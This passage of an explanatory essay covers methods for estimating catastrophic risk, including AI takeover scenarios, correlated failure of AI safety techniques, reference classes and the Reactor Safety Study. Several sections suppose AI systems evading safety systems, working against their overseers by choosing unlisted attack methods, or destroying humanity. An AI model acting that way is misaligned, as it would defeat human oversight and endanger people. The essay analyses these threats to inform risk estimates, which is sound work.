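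It is less demanding than it sounds. If two stories each have a 50% chance of being true, the chance that at least one is true is already 75%. Someone who gave each of the four stories 53% would put the risk at 0.47⁴, or 4.9%, which is the chance that all four are false. Getting the risk below 1% would take about 68% for each story, and getting it down to 0.01% would take 90%. The argument therefore challenges people who think the risk is negligible, but not people who put it at 4%.

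The model also assumes that destruction is certain if all four stories fail. Rory Svarc questions this assumption in *Defending Alignment*. He observes that nation-states have long-term goals that conflict with those of many people, yet this alone wouldn't convince anyone that they will destroy humanity. We would expect to hear about a mechanism, such as nuclear weapons, and about the people who control it. He also thinks an AI might want some power without wanting it enough to destroy humanity for it. Cappelen and colleagues reply that deterrence keeps states in check, but it works only when the two sides are roughly comparable in strength, and humans may be unable to deter a vastly more powerful AI.

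That is a good reason to doubt the comparison with states, but it is also the beginning of a destruction story. The original paper deliberately leaves out how AI would destroy humanity, and Svarc's objection suggests that nobody can judge the alignment story properly without considering this. Leonard Dung, another philosopher who commented on the paper, holds that neither side may treat its own view as true until someone disproves it, which seems the better rule. Under it, someone who puts the risk at 0.01% would have to explain how humanity survives, and someone who puts it at 66% would have to explain how AI destroys humanity.

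### When every safeguard has to fail

Dependence hardly changed the total for the grid, but it can greatly change an estimate in which several safeguards must all fail. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If the techniques always fail together, the chance is 10%, the same as with a single technique.

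Dung and Mai then compare seven real techniques with seven conditions under which they could fail, and tentatively conclude that the techniques share many of these weaknesses. For example, very different techniques could all fail if developers won't accept worse performance in exchange for safety. The analysis is theoretical, so it doesn't measure how often the techniques would fail together in practice.

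The same problem affects the survival stories. Suppose there is an even chance that humanity is competent at managing AI. If it is, each story has an 80% chance of succeeding; if it isn't, each has a 20% chance. Every story then has a 50% chance when considered alone, just as for the moderate optimist, but the risk of destruction is

0.5 × 0.2⁴ + 0.5 × 0.8⁴ = 20.6%,

more than three times her 6.25%. Every failure is evidence that humanity is not competent, so the right figures to put into the formula are 50%, 32%, 24% and 21%.

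One safeguard can also weaken another. Cappelen and colleagues describe a scenario in which a safety system stops an AI from destroying a small city in 2030, so nobody bans further research. In 2040, a more powerful AI gets past the same safety system and destroys humanity. If the city had been destroyed, the shock might have led to a ban. They don't conclude that people should let accidents happen, but anyone multiplying the safeguards' chances of failure needs to consider that successful oversight can make a ban less likely.

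### How the choice of decomposition moves the answer

Nate Soares of MIRI also counts what has to happen for humanity to survive, but is far more pessimistic. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (So8res, 2022), he puts the chance of ruin from misaligned AI within our lifetimes above 90%. He argues that for humanity to survive, the state of the world must allow someone to deploy AI safely, researchers must solve the technical problem of alignment in time, and the organisation that builds the AI must be able to tell real solutions from false ones. Each of these requires many other things to go right.

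In Cappelen and colleagues' model, any one success is enough to save humanity, while in Soares's, humanity needs nearly all of them. If four things each have an independent 50% chance, the risk of destruction is 6.25% when one success is enough and 93.75% when all four are necessary. Two people could therefore agree on every probability and still reach opposite conclusions, so they first need to settle which items are alternatives and which are requirements. Soares grants that his list is partly a mix of the two, since a good enough technical solution might make up for poor coordination.

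Soares also answers the objection that multiplying several fairly low chances of success makes survival look too unlikely. He agrees that the chance of survival is higher than the product, because the requirements are correlated and a humanity able to meet one is more likely to meet the others. He remains pessimistic because he doubts that humanity is that competent, and cites the American government's response to COVID-19.

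One reader objected that the model leaves out the step where a rogue AI has to defeat humanity. Another replied that human intelligence is so limited that an early AI of this kind would win. If the first reader is right, the model overestimates the probability of ruin, much as it would if it left out a scenario in which humanity survives.

### Using both and reconciling them

Dung recommends estimating the risk twice, once from a list of ways to be destroyed and once from a list of ways to survive. Both lists will usually omit some possibilities, so the first tends to underestimate the risk and can serve as a lower bound, while the second tends to overestimate it and can serve as an upper bound. He thinks Cappelen and colleagues neglected futures in which many powerful AI systems, possibly all of them misaligned, keep one another in check. Adding a category for "all other ways to survive"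 wouldn't solve this, he says, because nobody can estimate the probability of futures they haven't thought about.

Cappelen and colleagues accept this as a fifth story and agree that their method gives an upper bound, but doubt that the bound is much too high. They compare the method to estimating whether a friend will come to a party by listing the obvious reasons he might not, such as illness, a better party or a cancelled babysitter. The list works well because few people stay away for any other reason. But we know that because we have seen many parties, and nobody has seen whether a civilisation survives extremely powerful AI.

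Both bounds hold even if the list leaves out some stories, but they can fail if the probabilities of the listed stories are wrong. A person who is much too hopeful about alignment will get an "upper bound" below the true risk, and the reverse multiple-stage fallacy can push a "lower bound" above it. Such mistakes sometimes show up as a lower bound that is higher than the upper bound.

Suppose a second team of engineers starts from the ways the country could avoid a long blackout. It avoids one if nothing damages transformers across much of the country, which they think is 80% likely, or if the operator replaces the damaged transformers in time, which they think is 75% likely. Their estimate of the risk is therefore 0.20 × 0.25 = 5%. But the first team got 6.2% from just three routes to a blackout, so at least one team must be wrong.

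The teams compare their steps and find that the second team based its 75% on repairs after ordinary faults. Both teams agree that the chance of slow replacement after widespread damage is 50%. The second team's estimate becomes 0.20 × 0.50 = 10%, which no longer contradicts the first team's. The two results still differ because the second team considered damage from any cause, while the first counted only solar storms, cyberattacks and ice storms.

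## Allowing for routes nobody has listed, and reporting the result

If the three routes on the engineers' list are independent, their combined risk is 6.4%, but the engineers had put the overall risk at 10% before they worked through any scenario. The gap has three likely explanations.

The engineers may have missed some routes. If the 10% and the three separate estimates are all correct, the unlisted remainder must be about 3.9%, because

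1 − 0.936 × 0.961 = 10%.

"Everything else" would then be more likely than any single route on the list.

The engineers may instead have misjudged the probability of a step. All three routes require transformer replacement to be slow, which the engineers think is 50% likely. If slow replacement were certain, the three routes would total 12.5%, so raising its probability to 80% would bring the total to 10% without any new route.

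Or somebody may have picked the 10% without evidence, perhaps because it is a round number. In that case, the engineers should drop it and keep the 6.4% until they find a reason to change it.

If the engineers set "other" to 3.9% just to make the total 10%, no evidence could change that total. If they later cut the ice-storm estimate from 3% to 1%, for example, the remainder would grow to 5.8%. They need to estimate the remainder without starting from the total they expect. They can't rely on instinct either, since even experienced mechanics underestimated "all other problems" when branches were missing from a fault tree.

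### What happened to the Reactor Safety Study

The best-known test of a long list of scenarios comes from nuclear power. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, led by Norman Rasmussen of MIT, analysed two American plants in detail and put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. Its summary compared the danger to the public from 100 reactors with that from meteorites.

The NRC then asked a group chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. In 1978 the group endorsed the method and recommended using it more widely. It couldn't tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but it concluded that the stated margins of error were far too narrow. It also held that no set of event trees and fault trees can include everything, so analysts should try to show that whatever they left out adds little to the risk. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew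 its endorsement of the summary.

Two months later, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and cooling water escaped. The operators mistakenly thought the system held too much water and cut back the emergency cooling. About half the core melted. American power reactors had run for some 400 or 500 reactor-years by then, so at the study's rate the chance of a core melt by that date was only about 2%.

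However, the accident involved small leaks and operator errors, which the study had identified as important sources of risk, although it hadn't analysed a plant of this design. Fire came closer to being a missing route. In March 1975, a worker using a candle to look for air leaks at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama set fire to electrical cables, and the fire disabled much of the safety equipment. Later assessments found that at some plants fires can add as much to the risk as the equipment failures that early studies concentrated on.

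The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years. At the study's rate of 1 in 20,000, we would expect one core melt in that time. There have been three major accidents (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011), or about one per 6,700 reactor-years. If the study's rate were correct, the chance of three or more would be about 8%, so the record suggests, but doesn't prove, that the estimate was too low. Chernobyl was also a Soviet design quite unlike the two plants in the study. The United States alone has had one core melt in more than 4,000 reactor-years, which is only mildly surprising at the study's rate.

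Three reactors melted down at Fukushima, so counting reactors instead of accidents gives five meltdowns, or one per 4,000 reactor-years. Those three meltdowns were not independent, because a single tsunami had knocked out the reactors' backup power.

### Allowing for a flawed model

If a whole model can be wrong, the engineers can give that possibility a probability of its own. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg proposed this in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), a paper on risks with tiny probabilities and enormous stakes. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument behind the estimate is sound. Then

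P(X) = P(A) × P(X given A) + P(not A) × P(X given not A).

Analysts usually report only P(X given A). Suppose the engineers are 80% confident in their model, and think the risk would be 25% if the model is wrong. The corrected estimate is

0.8 × 6.4% + 0.2 × 25% = 10.1%.

This nearly matches their original 10%, but it doesn't confirm it, because both new inputs are judgements too. The result changes a good deal when they do:

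| Chance the model is wrong | Risk of 10% if wrong | Risk of 25% if wrong | Risk of 50% if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.8% | 8.3% | 10.8% |
| 20% | 7.1% | 10.1% | 15.1% |
| 40% | 7.8% | 13.8% | 23.8% |

For the first input, the engineers could look at how often later reviews found serious errors in similar studies. The second is harder to estimate because a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, so finding a flaw doesn't make the blackout likely, and some flaws make the risk look too high. The 25% should be an average over all the ways the model could be wrong. The engineers have to account for unlisted routes either in that average or separately. If they add 3.9% for unlisted routes and then apply a correction that also includes them, they count those routes twice.

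The correction matters most when the calculated risk is very small. Suppose a physicist calculates that an experiment has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a disaster. If there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that her argument is flawed, and a 1-in-10,000 risk of disaster if it is, the possibility of a flaw adds a risk of one in ten million, a hundred times her own figure. Checking the argument would then be more useful than refining the calculation. More careful arithmetic would not have exposed the mistake behind an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954, which Ord and his co-authors discuss. The bomb released about two and a half times the expected energy because its designers had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in it wouldn't contribute to the explosion.

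### Checking the total against similar cases

The engineers can also estimate the total without listing any routes. They choose a *reference class*, a set of cases similar enough to serve as a guide, and count how often the catastrophe happened. Suppose 40 comparable grids had four long blackouts between them in 25 years. That is four in 1,000 grid-years, or 0.4% a year, which gives 7.7% over 20 years. The count includes blackouts from causes that no engineer would have thought to list. But with only four events, the data are consistent with anything from about 2% to 19% over 20 years, so they don't rule out either 6.4% or 10%.

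Choosing the class is much harder when the event has never happened. Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, collected reference classes for the risk that artificial general intelligence (AGI) more capable than people would cause human extinction. His weighted averages for a 50-year period differ by a factor of more than 1,000:

| Reference class | What he measured | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|
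| A far more intelligent species appears | Share of other species that go extinct | 6.69% |
| Threatening inventions | Chance of human extinction | 3.94% |
| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | 2.29% |
| AI systems so far | Chance that one kills everybody | 0.07% |
| Other alleged extinction threats, such as asteroids | Chance of human extinction | 0.005% |

Depending on how he combined them, his estimate of the risk of AI-caused extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, with averages from about 0.03% to 4%. His estimate of the share of humanity's present resources that AI would control ranged from 5% to 60%. The extinction figures therefore don't cover the whole risk for someone who worries about permanent loss of control.

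The figure for inventions shows how much depends on the analyst's choices. No invention has caused human extinction, so a simple count would give zero. Freitas-Groff avoids this with a standard statistical assumption that works like half an extinction and half a non-extinction added to the data. After *n* threatening inventions without an extinction, the estimate for the next is

0.5 / (n + 1).

With seven inventions this gives 6.25%, and with 80 it gives 0.62%. An analyst can therefore change the answer tenfold by counting broad categories of invention instead of individual inventions.

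Critics call this sort of exercise "reference-class tennis", because each side can answer the other with a class that suits it. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that it helps to know which ones a person needs for a high or low estimate. People who expect AI to treat humans as humans have treated other animals will get higher figures than people who compare AI with asteroids. His range is too wide to correct an estimate of 1% or 10%, but it gives reason to doubt that the risk is obviously zero or close to certain. He offers his figures as a starting point to adjust.

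### Looking for the missing routes

Reference classes can help estimate the size of the remainder, but they don't identify what is in it. Carpenter and colleagues propose shrinking it through repeated "dark speculation", in which one team writes detailed catastrophe scenarios and a separate group of underwriters estimates how often each would happen and what it would cost. The process sorts possible catastrophes into those people have observed, those they have imagined, and those nobody has imagined yet. Each new scenario moves an event from the third category to the second.

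The resulting estimate of expected losses per year is

(rate × average loss) for observed events + (rate × average loss) for imagined events.

Suppose observed catastrophes happen once in 10 years and cost $1 billion each, and imagined ones would happen once in 100 years and cost $20 billion each. The estimated annual cost is $100 million plus $200 million, or $300 million. An analyst who skips the exercise and would notice only a quarter of the imagined risk on her own gets $150 million.

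The formula has no term for events nobody has imagined, so the method can reduce the remainder but can't measure it. The comparison also doesn't prove that speculation makes an estimate more accurate, because Carpenter and colleagues measure the other analyst's error against their own estimate and assume that the underwriters' errors in judging losses average out to zero. If the underwriters thought the $20 billion catastrophe would happen once in 10 years when the true rate was once in 1,000, their estimate would be $2.1 billion a year instead of $120 million. An analyst who ignored imagined events would be much closer, at $100 million.

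This is why the paper recommends separating the underwriters from the writers. Underwriters who had no part in imagining a frightening story should find it easier to doubt it and give it a low probability. But separation only helps if the underwriters are calmer than the writers. In the paper's model, anxious underwriters can raise an estimate enough for a regulator to ban a technology, a mistake that somebody who never heard the story would have avoided.

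The model makes other questionable assumptions. It treats each catastrophe as independent of earlier ones, although one successful cyberattack may inspire others. It also assumes that nobody changes their behaviour after reading the scenarios, but an AI system working against its overseers might choose a method missing from the published list. Carpenter and colleagues therefore suggest keeping some scenarios private. They also warn that people who have speculated a lot may become overconfident and underestimate what they still haven't imagined.

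The engineers could watch how much each new round adds. If the next three routes they think of have probabilities of 1%, 0.5% and 0.25%, they might expect the rest to add only another 0.25%. That would be reasonable if they were finding the most likely routes first, but they may just be running out of ideas. A few rounds with people from other fields would help them tell the difference.

Some lists include a category for whatever doesn't fit elsewhere. In July 2026 the computer scientist Boaz Barak sorted AI failures into five families in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*. The first four are catastrophic misuse, loss of control to AI, concentration of power among a few people, and a shift of world power towards authoritarian states. He calls the fifth a "hot mess" and describes it as both "none of the above" and "all of the above". He gives no probabilities, but guesses that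 if AI turns out very badly, it will be this way.

If that guess means a chance of more than half, the catch-all is larger than the other four combined. A reader who gave the first four a combined 4% chance would have to put the total above 8%. Most of the extra risk would still come from dangers people already know about. Barak's example combines familiar dangers. Job losses turn the public against AI, a terrorist attack leads the government to restrict it, and a secret race between the United States and China ends with one side tempted to strike first. An analyst could look for such combinations by asking how the listed dangers would affect one another, but this wouldn't help her find a danger nobody has thought of.

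### Whether such numbers belong in policy

After all these corrections, the engineers' estimate still depends heavily on judgement. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments shouldn't use estimates like this for AI. They write that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic with past cases, a reliable theory or a record of good forecasts, and that none of these exists for AI extinction. Astronomers, by contrast, can extrapolate from thousands of small asteroid impacts to large ones, and data from nuclear weapons tests help them work out how large an impact would have to be to cause a global catastrophe.

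Narayanan and Kapoor also point to how much the forecasts vary. In the tournament that asked AI experts and superforecasters about extinction by 2100, a quarter of the experts gave at least 12% and another quarter gave 0.25% or less. A quarter of the superforecasters gave close to zero. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the estimates are too high overall, because people who worry about AI are more likely to join the groups that make these forecasts. They also argue that a democratic government can't legitimately restrict what people may do on the basis of a guess, because it needs reasons it can explain to them.

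Their most technical argument is that scoring can't identify a forecaster who exaggerates rare risks. They compare a forecaster who always gives the true probability with one who does the same but never goes below 1%. If the two answer different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0% to 100%, it would take about a trillion forecasts to tell reliably from their Brier scores which is better. With a floor of *e*, their forecasts differ on only a fraction *e* of the questions, and on those their scores differ by about *e*² on average. The average difference across all questions is therefore about *e*³, or one in a million for a 1% floor, which is tiny compared with the random variation in scores.

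The figure of a trillion assumes that the two answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, their scores would differ only where the true probability was below 1%, so most of the luck would cancel out. By a similar calculation, about 80,000 questions would then be enough, and the two would disagree on only about 800 of them. Researchers could in principle collect 800 questions about unlikely events, although doing well on those might be little evidence of doing well on questions about AI.

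### A test over 25 years

There is a small record of long-range forecasts. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, examines forecasts from 13 people in 1988 and 34 people in 1997. Both groups estimated how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast changes to national borders.

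The researchers used a Brier score from 0 to 1, half the scale of the forecasting tournament described earlier. Always answering 50% scores 0.25. On nuclear weapons, specialists averaged 0.034 and the others 0.057. The specialists even beat a rule based on advance knowledge of how often such changes would happen. On borders, specialists averaged 0.097 and the others 0.092, so expertise made no clear difference. Accuracy fell with time on both subjects, but about two and a half times as fast on borders.

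This is evidence against the view that nobody can forecast anything 25 years ahead, though Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that it is thin. Only four people in the 1988 group were specialists in nuclear weapons, and only three countries on the list, India, Pakistan and North Korea, became declared nuclear powers. The specialists would have looked even better if Iran had built a bomb, but a nuclear war would have eliminated their advantage.

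The test also provides little evidence about small risks. Forecasters had to answer in steps of 10 percentage points and round anything below 5% to zero. As a result, 65% of all the answers were zero. An engineer who believed the risk from an ice storm was 3% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was impossible.

### Using a range and a threshold

Poor precision matters only if it could change a decision. Suppose a long blackout would cost $10 billion, and the regulator can halve the risk by spending $100 million on spare transformers. The purchase pays for itself if

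½ × P(blackout) × $10 billion > $100 million,

that is, if the risk is above 2%. The regulator can buy the transformers without settling whether the risk is 6.4% or 10%. If they cost $450 million, the threshold would be 9%, and the argument about the remainder would suddenly matter.

A regulator who refuses to give a number but turns down the $100 million purchase, and accepts the other figures, is still acting as if the risk were below 2%. Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree with this reasoning, since they want governments to choose policies that suit a range of estimates. But they also want these policies to do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible, and they reject restrictions on AI development. One reader of their essay asked why the policies shouldn't also have to work if the risk is high. That seems a fair demand, because uncertainty about the estimates isn't evidence that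 the low ones are right.

Thresholds are less useful for human extinction. Forecasters disagree by a factor of 100 or more, so many thresholds fall within the range of their estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that if somebody treats extinction as almost infinitely bad, even a tiny probability will justify nearly any measure to prevent it. The threshold is then so low that no plausible estimate could fall below it, so forecasting the risk more accurately would not change the decision.

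### Belief and Plausibility

A single probability also doesn't show how much evidence supports it. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) proposes reporting two more numbers with it. He illustrates them with a six-sided die. Somebody has seen only three of its sides, one with a star and two blank.

*Belief* is the strength of the evidence for an outcome. Only one side definitely has a star, so the Belief that the die will land on a star is 1/6. *Plausibility* is 1 minus the strength of the evidence against the outcome. Two sides definitely have no star, so the Plausibility is 4/6. The difference between the two, 3/6, is ignorance. If someone insists on a probability, Lohn suggests 1/3, because one in three of the visible sides has a star.

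That 1/3 depends on the assumption that the hidden sides are like the visible ones. Someone who thought each hidden side had an even chance of a star would say 5/12. Belief and Plausibility don't require either assumption.

For a catastrophe, Lohn writes the evidence as three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that it will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). Then

Belief = C, Plausibility = C + I, and probability = C / (C + N).

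An expert who gives AI extinction a 25% chance might assign 0.25 to extinction, 0.75 to no extinction and 0 to "don't know", which means she knows everything relevant and the rest is chance. Or she might assign 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996, which means she has almost no evidence either way. The probability is the same, but the Plausibility is 25% in the first case and 99.7% in the second. To tell these cases apart, Lohn wants policymakers to also ask how strong the evidence is that extinction will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

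The questions are useful even without the calculation. Combining the answers is harder. Lohn takes two independent experts who are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance, their combined Belief is 32%. If they represent certainty that no catastrophe will happen, it is about 4% under one standard rule and 3% under another. The analyst therefore has to find out what the experts meant by those remainders, and which rule suits the way they disagree. Lohn admits that the choice of rule is a serious weakness and that some combinations give paradoxical results. He also accepts that experts may be worse at judging Belief than probability, because they have had less practice.

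Suppose the grid engineers answer his two questions with 5% for a long blackout and 73% against, leaving 22% for ignorance. The formula gives a probability of 6.4%, a Belief of 5% and a Plausibility of 27%. The regulator can still buy the $100 million transformers with confidence, because even the Belief is above the 2% threshold. For the $450 million version, the 9% threshold lies between the Belief and the Plausibility, so the regulator has good reason to pay for more research before deciding.

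## How far to move when a scenario proves harder or easier than expected

The regulator pays for the research, and some months later the engineers learn that the solar-storm scenario is much harder than they had thought. They had estimated the total risk at 10%, including scenarios they hadn't listed. The new estimate could be anywhere from just under 10% to about 6%, depending on what makes the scenario hard.

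### An obstacle on one route only

If the finding is that the grid's transformers can survive even an extreme solar storm, it removes the solar-storm route and leaves the others as they were. That route contributed 1.5 percentage points, so

10% − 1.5% = 8.5%.

(The exact figure is nearer 8.6%, because the routes overlap slightly.)

The failure of one of the three scenarios would reduce the risk by a third, to 6.7%, only if the three routes were equally likely and there were no others. If the finding rules out only the March story, the total hardly changes.

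Most research lowers the estimated probability of a step without ruling it out. Lowering the chance of wide damage from 25% to 5% would cut the route to 0.3% and the total to 8.8%. If research instead showed that every large storm causes wide damage, the route would rise to 12% × 50% = 6%, and the total to 14.5%. Good news about an unlikely route can lower the total by at most the small amount the route contributed, but bad news can raise it by several times as much.

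### An obstacle that several routes share

We might instead find that a solar storm can't cause a long blackout because the operator would replace the damaged transformers in time. All three routes depend on how quickly transformers are replaced, so this finding is also evidence about the other two.

Before the study, the engineers gave quick replacement a 50% chance. They put the total risk at 2% if replacement is quick and 18% if it is slow, which averages to 10%. The study can be wrong. It has a 90% chance of finding the storm route blocked if replacement is quick, and a 30% chance if replacement is slow.

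Out of 100 such grids, 50 have quick replacement, and the study finds the route blocked in 45 of them. It also finds the route blocked in 15 of the 50 grids with slow replacement. So 45 of the 60 blocked results, or 75%, come from grids with quick replacement, and after a blocked result the total risk is

0.75 × 2% + 0.25 × 18% = 6%.

The other 40 grids get an open result, and only five of them have quick replacement. After an open result the total risk is

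0.125 × 2% + 0.875 × 18% = 16%.

(Both figures treat the study purely as evidence about replacement and ignore the small direct effect of losing or confirming the storm route itself.)

The blocked result lowers the total by 4 points, although the storm route contributed only 1.5, because the engineers have learned something about every route that depends on replacement. How much they learn depends on the gap between the 90% and 30% chances of finding the route blocked. If the chance had been 90% either way, a blocked result would leave the total at 10%.

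### Why expected evidence cannot shift an estimate

Before the study, the engineers expected a blocked result with a probability of 60% and an open one with a probability of 40%. The two possible estimates average to the one they started with:

0.6 × 6% + 0.4 × 16% = 10%.

This is true of any evidence. Yudkowsky, in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, derives it by splitting the probability of a hypothesis H according to whether some evidence E turns up:

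P(H) = P(H given E) × P(E) + P(H given not E) × P(not E).

The right-hand side is the average of the two possible later estimates, weighted by how likely each one is, and it has to equal the present estimate. Statisticians call this the law of total expectation. The engineers can still predict that their estimate will probably fall. But a fall would be 4 points and a rise would be 6, so the two cancel out when weighted by their probabilities.

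Yudkowsky's example of breaking the rule comes from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and described their trials in 1631. The court took a wicked life as proof of guilt, but it also took a good life as proof, on the grounds that witches try to appear virtuous. An analyst makes the same mistake if she treats an open route to catastrophe as proof of danger and a blocked one as a sign that the real danger must be somewhere worse. If one result raises her estimate, the other has to lower it.

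The engineers should write down how they would respond to each result before the study is finished, because people who see only one result can easily miss a mismatch between their current estimate and their planned updates. Suppose one engineer says that a blocked result would bring her to 8% and an open one to 20%. With a 60% chance of a blocked result, her average is 12.8%, but her current estimate is 10%. Either that estimate is too low, or she plans to lower it too little after a blocked result or raise it too much after an open one.

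### Attackers who switch to another method

When a defence blocks an attacker's first route, the attacker may switch to the next-best one. This *substitution* can cancel most of the defence's benefit. It doesn't occur when an operator strengthens its transformers against solar storms, because a storm doesn't respond to defences.

The engineers' 2% for a cyberattack comes from a 5% chance that a capable attacker appears in the next 20 years and a 40% chance that his best method works. Suppose new safeguards cut that method's chance of success to 10%. With no alternative, he would succeed with a probability of only 0.5%, and the total risk would fall from 10% to 8.5%. But if his next method has a 35% chance of working, he will use that one instead, and the cyberattack risk will be

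5% × 35% = 1.75%.

The total then falls only to 9.75%. To get the full benefit, the operator would have to bring every method down to 10%.

Enders and Sandler (1993) analysed quarterly data on transnational terrorism from 1968 to 1988 and found that metal detectors in airports reduced skyjackings but increased kidnappings, other hostage-taking and assassinations. The University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism* reports that the detectors reduced hijackings without changing the total number of terrorist incidents. An earlier study by William Landes had found far fewer hijackings in the three years after American airports installed the detectors. Anyone who looked only at hijackings would have thought that the risk from terrorism had fallen.

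Ordinary criminals seem to switch less. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed more than 100 evaluations of measures that make particular crimes harder, and concluded that displacement is the exception rather than the rule. Displacement appeared in 26% of 574 observations, and the opposite, a benefit that spread beyond the measure's target, appeared in 27%. Evaluators can only find displacement where they look for it, so the true share may be higher. A thief who finds one car locked may also just go home, whereas a group that wants hostages for a political purpose has a reason to keep trying. If the attacker in the grid example switched only a quarter of the time, and still used his original method the rest of the time, the cyberattack risk would be about 0.8%.

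Attackers also do research, and analysts disagree about whether ordinary risk assessment can allow for it. A US National Research Council committee objected that terrorists adapt, which makes it problematic to assign probabilities to attacks or put them in event trees. Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010) report this objection in *Probabilistic risk analysis and terrorism risk* and defend the method, arguing that all probabilities depend on what the analyst knows, whether they concern terrorists or earthquakes. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, reply that attackers will act on what they know, which may be more than the analyst knows.

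In their example, an attacker can try plan A, which has a 30% chance of success, or plan B, which has a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can protect heavily against one plan, cutting the deaths from that plan to 100,000, or partly against both, cutting the deaths from either to 200,000. If the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work, he will switch to A in the 40% of cases where it won't. Protecting only against B, which looks like the attacker's obvious choice, then saves 540,000 lives on average, while dividing the protection saves 576,000.

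The research also raises the attacker's chance of success from 60% to 72%, because he no longer wastes his one attempt on a plan that would have failed. Brown and Cox say the defender is safest when the attacker can research both plans, since he will then sometimes call off the attack. But by their figures, the chance of a successful attack is still 72%.

In the grid example, how far the engineers should move their estimate after researching the attacker's best method depends on what he can find out about it. Suppose the 40% for that method is an average, because it has either a 10% or a 70% chance of working and nobody yet knows which. An attacker who can't find out will use it in either case, so if the engineers discover that the chance is 10%, they can cut their estimate from 2% to 0.5%. An attacker who can find out will use the method if its chance is 70% and switch to his 35% method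 if it isn't, which gives him an average chance of 52.5%. The risk from him is therefore about 2.6% before the engineers' discovery, which lowers it only to 1.75%.

Ezell and colleagues are right that an analyst can assign probabilities to an attacker's choices, and Brown and Cox accept that she can model what he might learn. She just has to estimate how likely he is to succeed by any method he might choose, rather than by the method she finds most plausible. But publishing her estimate may change the probability. Brown and Cox imagine an attacker who reads the defender's ranking of five possible attacks and picks the third, because he assumes that the defender has prepared for the first two and that the last two probably wouldn't work.

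### When a search finds nothing

Sometimes an expert fails to find a way to cause the catastrophe, even though nobody has discovered an obstacle. Say she thinks there is a 60% chance that a workable method exists for keeping the grid down for two weeks by hacking, and she spends a month looking for one without success. How much this should reassure her depends on how likely she was to find the method if it exists.

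Suppose that chance is 30%. In 100 such cases, a method exists in 60, and she finds it in 18 and misses it in 42. In the other 40 there is nothing to find. She therefore comes back empty-handed in 82 cases, and a method exists in 42 of those, or 51%. If *p* is the probability that a workable method exists and *q* is the probability of finding it if it does, then by the definition of conditional probability

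P(method exists given a failed search) = p(1 − q) / (1 − pq).

The top of the fraction is the chance that a method exists and she misses it, and the bottom is the chance that she finds nothing, whether or not one exists. If *q* is 80% instead of 30%, the failed search leaves a 23% chance that a method exists. If the cyberattack route depends on such a method, its 2% estimate falls to 1.7% after the weaker search and to 0.8% after the stronger one.

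The expert may misjudge her own *q*. The operator could test her by hiding ten known weaknesses in a copy of its control system and counting how many she finds. It could also hire more searchers. If *q* is 30% for each searcher and their chances are independent, the probability that a method exists falls to 42% after two failures and about 4% after ten. But ten people with the same training may all overlook the same thing, in which case the failures after the first provide almost no further evidence.

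Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, discusses an argument that works like a failed search. In Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle*, a form of ice called Ice-9 is solid at room temperature and turns any water it touches into more of itself, so a single crystal could freeze the oceans. Some people argue that no such ice can exist, because the molecules in the oceans have fallen into so many arrangements by chance that a crystal would have formed by now. Nielsen replies that even a moderately complicated arrangement is extremely unlikely to form by chance, although somebody might still design it. In terms of the formula, *q* is high for simple arrangements and close to zero for complicated ones, so finding the oceans still liquid is strong evidence against a simple kind of Ice-9 but very weak evidence against a complicated one.

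If a successful search would be evidence of danger, a failed search can't also be evidence of danger, though it can be weak evidence of safety. Yudkowsky makes this point about the claim that the absence of sabotage was evidence of a Japanese-American fifth column, a secret network of enemy agents. Anyone who made that claim would also have to treat sabotage as evidence against the network.

### How somebody chose the scenario

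The same formula applies when someone else proposes the scenario, with *q* as the chance that they would have presented a workable route if one existed. Suppose there is a 50% chance that one of four routes to a catastrophe works, and otherwise none does. An advocate who has studied all four and presents her strongest case might pick the workable one 80% of the time. If her scenario then fails, the chance that one of the other three works is 17%. If she had picked a route at random as an illustration, *q* would be 25%, and the chance that one of the other three works would be 43%.

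A critic who refutes a scenario should ask its author whether it was her strongest case. If she meant it as a lower-bound scenario, its failure badly damages her argument. By contrast, showing that AI systems won't work in customer service would barely weaken Karnofsky's story, which used that job only as an example.

Authors also choose scenarios they can explain. Nielsen points out that any route to extinction that people can describe in detail doesn't, by definition, require superhuman intelligence. The routes a far more intelligent AI might find could be missing from every published list. He adds, however, that such an AI would still have to obey the laws of physics and mathematics. If a scenario fails because it needs more energy than is available, the same obstacle may block routes nobody can describe, but an AI might not be stopped by a coordination problem that no human team could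 solve.

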